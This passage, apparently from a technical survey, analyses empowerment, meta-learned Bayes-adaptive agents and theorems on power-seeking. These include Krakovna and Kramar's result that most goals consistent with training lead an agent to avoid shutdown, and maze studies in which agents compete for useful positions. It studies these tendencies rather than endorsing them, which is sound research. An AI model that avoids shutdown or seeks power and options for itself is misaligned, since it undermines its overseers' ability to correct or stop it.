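The agents discussed so far value options only for the rewards they could bring. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that curiosity also leads a universal agent such as AIXI to seek options. The argument uses empowerment, the measure of influence that some designers add to an agent's reward.

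For a sequence of actions z, with h the agent's history before it and h′ the history afterwards, empowerment is the largest possible value, over all ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information

I = E[ ln p(z|h′) − ln p(z|h) ].

A robot that knows the floor plan can choose either door of the hall. If it chooses at random, an observer has an even chance of guessing the door beforehand and knows it for certain once the robot is in a room. The hall's empowerment is therefore ln 2 nats, or 1 bit. The robot has no choice on the one-way ramp, so the ramp's empowerment is zero.

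Because p(z|h′) is often hard to calculate, researchers replace it with an estimate q(z|h′). The result, variational empowerment, equals I minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. This divergence measures the estimate's error and is zero only when q and p agree.

Hayashi and Takahashi apply this to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through all possible plans. They identify p with the optimal policy π\* and q with the agent's prediction ζ of what it will do, which gives

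variational empowerment = I − D(π\*‖ζ),

where D is the divergence, added up over the steps of the plan. As Self-AIXI learns, its predicted policy approaches the optimal one and D falls to zero. They conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment too.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because when D is zero, the estimate is as good as it can be for the agent's present situation, but that situation may offer little empowerment. The first row of this table assumes a divergence of 0.4 bits for illustration.

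| Robot's position and self-prediction | I (bits) | D (bits) | Variational empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, inaccurate | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hall, accurate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ramp, accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot on the ramp can predict its own behaviour perfectly because it has no choice. Reducing D therefore gives a robot no reason to choose the hall over the ramp.

Identifying p with a policy also causes a problem, because empowerment compares what someone could infer about an action before and after seeing its result, and a policy gives only the probability beforehand. For a plan of one step, Hayashi and Takahashi replace p(z|h′) with π\*(a|h), which is the same as p(z|h). The two logarithms then cancel, so I is zero everywhere, even in the hall. An optimal policy also doesn't generally choose actions in the way that maximises I. For example, a robot's optimal policy might always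 take the red door even though the blue one is available.

The argument also relies on Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI. Kim and Lee criticise the original proof for its ad hoc assumptions but give another proof that Self-AIXI gets arbitrarily close to optimal performance. The convergence result may therefore be sound, but it concerns expected reward, and an agent can earn the most available reward in a place with few options.

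Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate the supposed curiosity with a choice between two regions, one with many actions and partly known effects, the other with fewer actions and less information. They say that if both give the same short-term reward, an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the first. But a Bayes-optimal agent also prefers the first region if what it could learn or do there would raise its later rewards. If nothing there could raise them, AIXI has no reason to prefer it.

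A Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior may not try to keep its options open. For example, AIXI can have a prior that makes it expect punishment for doing anything other than nothing. It is still a universal, Bayes-optimal agent, but it will decline to move to a more empowered position as long as it expects a modest reward from doing nothing.

### Empowerment under unknown dynamics

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, distinguish the empowerment an agent actually has from its own estimate, which depends on its model of the world. Suppose the robot in the hall gives plan A a probability of b. Using its average dynamics, it expects each door to lead to the room shown on plan A with probability b and to the other room otherwise. Its estimated empowerment is then

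1 + b log₂ b + (1 − b) log₂(1 − b) bits.

| Probability of plan A | Estimated empowerment | Actual empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.95 | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the robot has no information about which door is which, its estimate is the same in the hall as on the ramp. More generally, the empowerment of the average dynamics can't exceed the average empowerment of the possible environments, so ignorance can reduce this estimate on average but never increase it.

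Listening to the lathe raises the robot's estimate from 0 to 0.28 bits. Exploring and improving its model can therefore help an agent's long-term empowerment, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes. But an agent that moves to the state with the highest estimate does not plan for this benefit. Salge and colleagues say that they did not design empowerment to encourage exploration, and that an agent can meet its goal by reaching a position with high empowerment, even if it knows little about its surroundings.

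Treating zero empowerment as equivalent to death can help an agent avoid traps it knows about. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Jimenez Rezende, 2015) uses empowerment to plan an agent's path through a maze filled with lava. But if the agent doesn't know what its actions do, a harmless place can look as bad as a fatal one.

Designers have to add something to make such an agent explore. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) moves the agent's score for an action towards the highest possible empowerment as the agent's predictions become less certain. This optimism encourages the agent to try actions it doesn't understand. If it had not yet learned about lava, the same rule could make an unexplored lava square in a maze look like the best place to go.

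## Do trained agents behave like Bayes-adaptive planners?

The agents discussed so far use a prior that someone wrote down for them. Most modern agents are trained neural networks, with no explicit prior and no instruction to apply Bayes' rule. But a network with memory can come to behave like a Bayes-adaptive planner if it trains in many different environments.

### The training distribution as a prior

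Suppose designers train a network to control the delivery robot. At the start of each training episode they pick plan A or plan B at random, without telling the network which. The network's memory lasts through the episode, and the designers clear it before the next one. Over many episodes, they adjust the network's weights to raise its average return. If p(w) is the share of episodes that use world w, that average is

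Σ p(w) V^π(w),

which is exactly what a Bayes-optimal agent with prior p maximises. The best possible network is therefore Bayes-optimal, with the training distribution as its prior. Researchers call this meta-learning, because training produces a network that itself learns in each new environment.

The network can learn Bayes' rule from the training episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes with the lathe running, 500 use each plan. The noise seems to come from the red door in 400 of the plan A episodes and 100 of the plan B episodes, so 80% of the episodes with that noise use plan A. After that noise, the network gets the most reward by taking the red door, which is also the best choice under a posterior of 0.8 for plan A. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument. Among training episodes that have looked the same so far, each environment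 appears in proportion to its posterior probability.

Ortega and colleagues also trained a small network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. Like the robot with its new route, an ideal predictor needs only two counts, in this case heads and tails. When they plotted the trained network's memory in two dimensions, the pattern closely resembled a grid of these two counts.

The argument assumes that training finds the best network, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The network's memory may be too small, or it may generalise badly to situations that never came up in training. A network trained only in plan A buildings would learn to take the ramp, but nothing in its training would teach it to listen for the lathe.

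### Early tests

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the idea on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with unknown average rewards. They trained ten networks per task, with episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

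Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent remembered. They could translate the networks' memories into the Bayes-optimal agents' beliefs quite accurately, but the reverse translation sometimes failed. They suspect that the networks kept some unnecessary detail, such as the order of heads and tails.

These results are good evidence that training can produce Bayes-optimal exploration. They don't show whether trained agents try to keep their options open, because pulling one arm of a bandit never makes the other unavailable.

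Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) added physical movement in *VariBAD*. One part of their network turns the agent's history into an approximate belief, and another uses that belief to choose actions. In one test, the agent had to find a hidden goal on a grid of 25 squares. Each attempt lasted 15 steps, after which the agent went back to its starting point. From the second attempt onwards, a Bayes-optimal agent did as well as one that was given the goal's location. VariBAD matched that performance from the third attempt, while posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling, took six attempts.

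In the grid, the agent knew where its moves would take it but not where the reward was. Zintgraf and colleagues also tested a simulated walking robot whose physical properties changed between tasks, so its dynamics were unknown. VariBAD adapted within one episode, but nobody could calculate the Bayes-optimal policy for comparison.

In a more recent survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) write that nobody has shown VariBAD to be Bayes-optimal on harder sets of tasks. On one benchmark, its success rate swung between 50% and 80% as it adapted, and it did much worse than a later method on tasks unlike those it had trained on.

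### Hidden rules and second chances

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, the most ambitious agent that Hoppmann and Scholz cover. AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Some tasks have hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. The agent has to discover these rules by trying things out, so it learns dynamics as well as rewards. On new tasks, it adapted within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players.

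Hoppmann and Scholz report that AdA improved with a larger network, a longer memory and a larger pool of training tasks, especially when these were combined. With too few tasks, a large network overfitted to them. One would expect this if the training tasks act as a prior, since a narrow prior is of little use in an unfamiliar environment.

Some of AdA's tasks involve irreversible actions, such as combining the wrong objects and losing both. But the agent gets several trials at a task, and the world resets between trials while its memory does not. To see why this matters, suppose a safe action earns 0.6 per trial. Combining two objects is equally likely to earn 1 in this trial and every later one, or to earn nothing and ruin the current trial. With k trials left, combining them first is worth

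½k + ½ × 0.6(k − 1) = 0.8k − 0.3,

and playing safe throughout is worth 0.6k. The agent should play safe if it has one trial left and experiment if it has two or more. If a mistake ruined every later trial too, experimenting would be worth only 0.5k, and the agent should always play safe.

Resets therefore let an agent learn from traps it could not otherwise escape. An agent trained only with resets has, in effect, a prior under which every mistake is temporary. It may explore very well in training and then take the same risks in an environment without resets.

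Designers can also train for caution. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), changes to the training procedure can make agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, whereas Bayes-optimal agents are neutral about both. Ortega and colleagues suggest changing how often each environment appears in training, depending on how well the agent does there. The untried action described earlier either raised an agent's reward by a fifth or left it with nothing forever. With a 10% chance of failure, a Bayes-optimal agent takes it. If designers double the frequency of environments where the action fails, relative to the others, the effective chance of failure becomes 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. This is above the threshold of one in six, so the trained agent keeps its current reward.

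### Learning from experts or from rewards

A network can also learn by imitating experts. Ortega and colleagues show that if the experts know which environment they are in and the network doesn't, the network learns to act like a Thompson sampler.

This makes a large difference to whether the agent keeps its options open.

| Problem | Imitates informed experts | Learns from its own rewards |
|---|---|---|
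| Junction, no signal | Goes to the junction, earns 0.5 | Takes the sure reward of 0.6 |
| Waiting, c = 0.1 | Acts at once, earns 0.5 | Waits, earns 0.9 |

An informed expert always goes to the junction and never waits, so the imitator does the same. The two networks would make opposite choices in both problems even if they had the same memory and trained in the same worlds.

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and many are then trained further with rewards. Text by people who were unsure can teach a model to ask questions and check before acting, but the model may also imitate people who already knew the answer and so act without checking. So it isn't obvious in advance whether a language-model agent will explore too little or too much.

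Success at a task is also inconclusive evidence of Bayes-adaptive planning. A language model that solves an unfamiliar-looking puzzle may have explored efficiently, or it may have been trained on similar puzzles and had little left to learn. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large general-purpose models increasingly do things that once required purpose-built meta-learning methods, but that it is hard to tell how much of this is real meta-learning without precise measures. A useful test would compare the model's choices with those of a Bayes-optimal agent that starts with the same information, as Mikulik and colleagues did for their small networks.

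### Retargetability

An option-counting argument may apply to a trained agent even if the agent isn't Bayes-optimal. Turner and colleagues left the extension from optimal policies to learned ones for later work, and Turner and Tadepalli began that work by dropping the assumption of optimality.

Let θ be something designers can set, such as the reward function they train with. Let p(A|θ) and p(B|θ) be the probabilities that the resulting agent brings about an outcome in set A or in set B. A setting favours whichever set has the higher probability. The decision-making procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if every orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions:

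1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings are all among those under consideration.
3. Different permutations never produce the same new setting from settings that favour A.

The theorem is that, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings then favour B as favour A. The proof uses the same counting argument as the Pac-Man example, except that a setting now only has to make an outcome more likely, not optimal. The agent does not have to want to survive. A Pac-Man that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also stays alive under four of the six assignments.

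Turner and Tadepalli apply this to a learner that doesn't know its rewards at the start. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves: down, up, left, right and jump. The learner tries moves over many trials, sometimes at random, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. Each move always gives the same reward, so the learner needs to try the best move only once to recognise it. In every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions lead the learner to settle on up, left, right or jump as on down.

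The learner's initial ignorance hardly matters because training removes it. If the learner explores on a tenth of trials, choosing evenly among the four moves it doesn't currently prefer, it has at most an 8% chance of never trying the best move in 100 trials.

However, the four-to-one ratio is unrelated to power. If down were the only move that kept the player alive, most reward functions over moves would lead the learner to die. To get a tendency to survive, we have to permute the rewards of later outcomes, and the learner then has to discover how to reach those outcomes.

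Ignorance of the dynamics can prevent a change in rewards from redirecting an agent. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for the items the player holds at the end of the game, such as a key in the first room and a sword further on. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so swapping the rewards for the key and the sword can't redirect it. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms will get the sword when its reward is higher than the key's. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and therefore more inclined to seek power.

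To see how much a learner would have to know, suppose Pac-Man doesn't know which passage on the right leads to the cherry and which to the apple. He plays some practice games before the one that counts. In each, he has a 10% chance of going right, whatever his goal is, and he learns where both passages lead from a single visit. The three outcomes have utilities 1, m and 0.

His knowledge matters only if death has the middle utility and m is above 1/2. He then goes right if he has learned the layout, because he can get his favourite fruit, and left if he hasn't, because a blind choice is worth only 1/2. After N practice games, the probability that he has learned the layout is

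1 − 0.9ᴺ,

which first exceeds one half when N is 7. From then on, four of the six assignments in every orbit make him more likely to go right than left, just as if he had known the layout from the start. With six practice games or fewer, only two of the six do when m is above 1/2.

So the theorem can hold for a learner that doesn't know the dynamics at first and isn't certain to learn them. But Pac-Man can practise only because dying in a practice game does him no lasting harm. An agent with one life has to weigh exploration against survival, as a Bayes-adaptive planner does. Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply their theorem to partially observable problems with infinitely many states, and a Bayes-adaptive MDP is usually one of these.

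### New situations

Another difficulty is that training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent that learns to reach it may have the goal of getting the coin or just of reaching the end, and we can tell which only by moving the coin.

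Suppose such an agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't reach any state it visited in training. The rewards of the new states had no effect on its training, so permuting them gives other goals that fit its past behaviour equally well. If there are n states that the agent could keep returning to, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

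The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward of one of these states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but collects the other state's reward on every visit. If shutdown was best before the swap, it must have had the higher reward. After the swap, the agent can collect that higher reward repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown. This works for every state whose expected discounted number of visits is above 1. With γ at 0.9, that includes any room the agent can reach within 22 steps and stay in.

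Krakovna and Kramar list several other simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks one at random from those that fit. They also assume the agent acts optimally in the new situation, which requires it to know the dynamics of a place it has never been. That may be reasonable in CoinRun, where running and jumping work as before. But in general, the newer the situation, the less likely the agent is to know what its actions will do.

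Their result can still hold despite this ignorance. Suppose nine doors lead to nine rooms that the agent can never leave, and it has no idea which door leads where. With γ at 0.9, it expects 10/9 discounted visits to each room if it picks a door at random. This is still above 1, so the same swaps work and carrying on is still better for at least 90% of goals. The agent carries on because rooms give reward repeatedly and shutdown gives it only once, not because it wants to keep open options that it can't use. If shutdown also gave reward at every step, carrying on would be better for only half of goals under uniformly distributed rewards, as for Pac-Man with unmarked passages.

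### POWER in mazes

Researchers have also calculated POWER numerically for agents in small mazes. They gave each cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1, worked out the optimal values, and repeated this for many sets of rewards. For agents that cared almost only about the next step, POWER was highest at junctions and lowest at dead ends. For agents with a γ of 0.99, it was highest in a few cells near the centre of the maze that were fairly close to every other cell. In versions with two agents, the agents tended to compete for useful positions even when their final goals didn't conflict.

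All these agents knew their dynamics. The researchers used value iteration, which applies Bellman's equation repeatedly and needs the transition probabilities. We can calculate how not knowing the dynamics would affect an agent that cares only about the next step. If it can choose among k cells, including the one it is in, its POWER is the mean of the largest of k reward draws, or k/(k + 1). If it has no idea which control does what, it can expect only the mean of a single draw, or 1/2.

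| Position | Cells to choose from | POWER if it knows its controls | Same average if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Junction | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A more patient agent would lose much less, because it could soon learn the controls. It would also have less to lose from being in a worse cell. By Turner and colleagues' bound, neighbouring cells differ in POWER by at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99, so cells ten steps apart differ by at most 0.1.

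### An experiment on unknown dynamics

No published experiment seems to vary how much an agent knows about its dynamics and measure how often it keeps its options open. The junction and waiting problems would be enough for a simple experiment of this kind.

For the junction problem, designers could train networks with memory on many short episodes. In each episode, they would draw one of the two worlds, a sure reward between 0 and 1, and a signal accuracy q between 1/2 and 1. Every network would receive the sure reward and q as inputs, but only some would also receive the identity of the world. For the waiting problem, designers would draw c between 0 and 1, and waiting would reveal the world. A third group of networks would face chance instead of ignorance, because designers would redraw the world just before the final action, making any earlier information about it useless.

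If all the draws are uniform, Bayes-optimal networks would keep their options open in these shares of episodes.

| What the network faces | Goes to the junction | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Known world | 100% | 0% |
| Unknown world | 75% | 50% |
| World redrawn before the final action | 50% | 0% |

Comparing the first two rows would show the effect of ignorance, which should be negative in one problem and positive in the other. The last two rows have the same average dynamics, so comparing them would show whether the network distinguishes ignorance from chance. The designers could also test the influence of the prior by training a network with the first world in 90% of episodes. That network should go to the junction 91% of the time instead of 75% in the same test episodes.

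A language model could take the same test as text, with the odds stated in the prompt. If it went to the junction no matter how large the sure reward or how accurate the signal, it would be keeping its options open out of habit.
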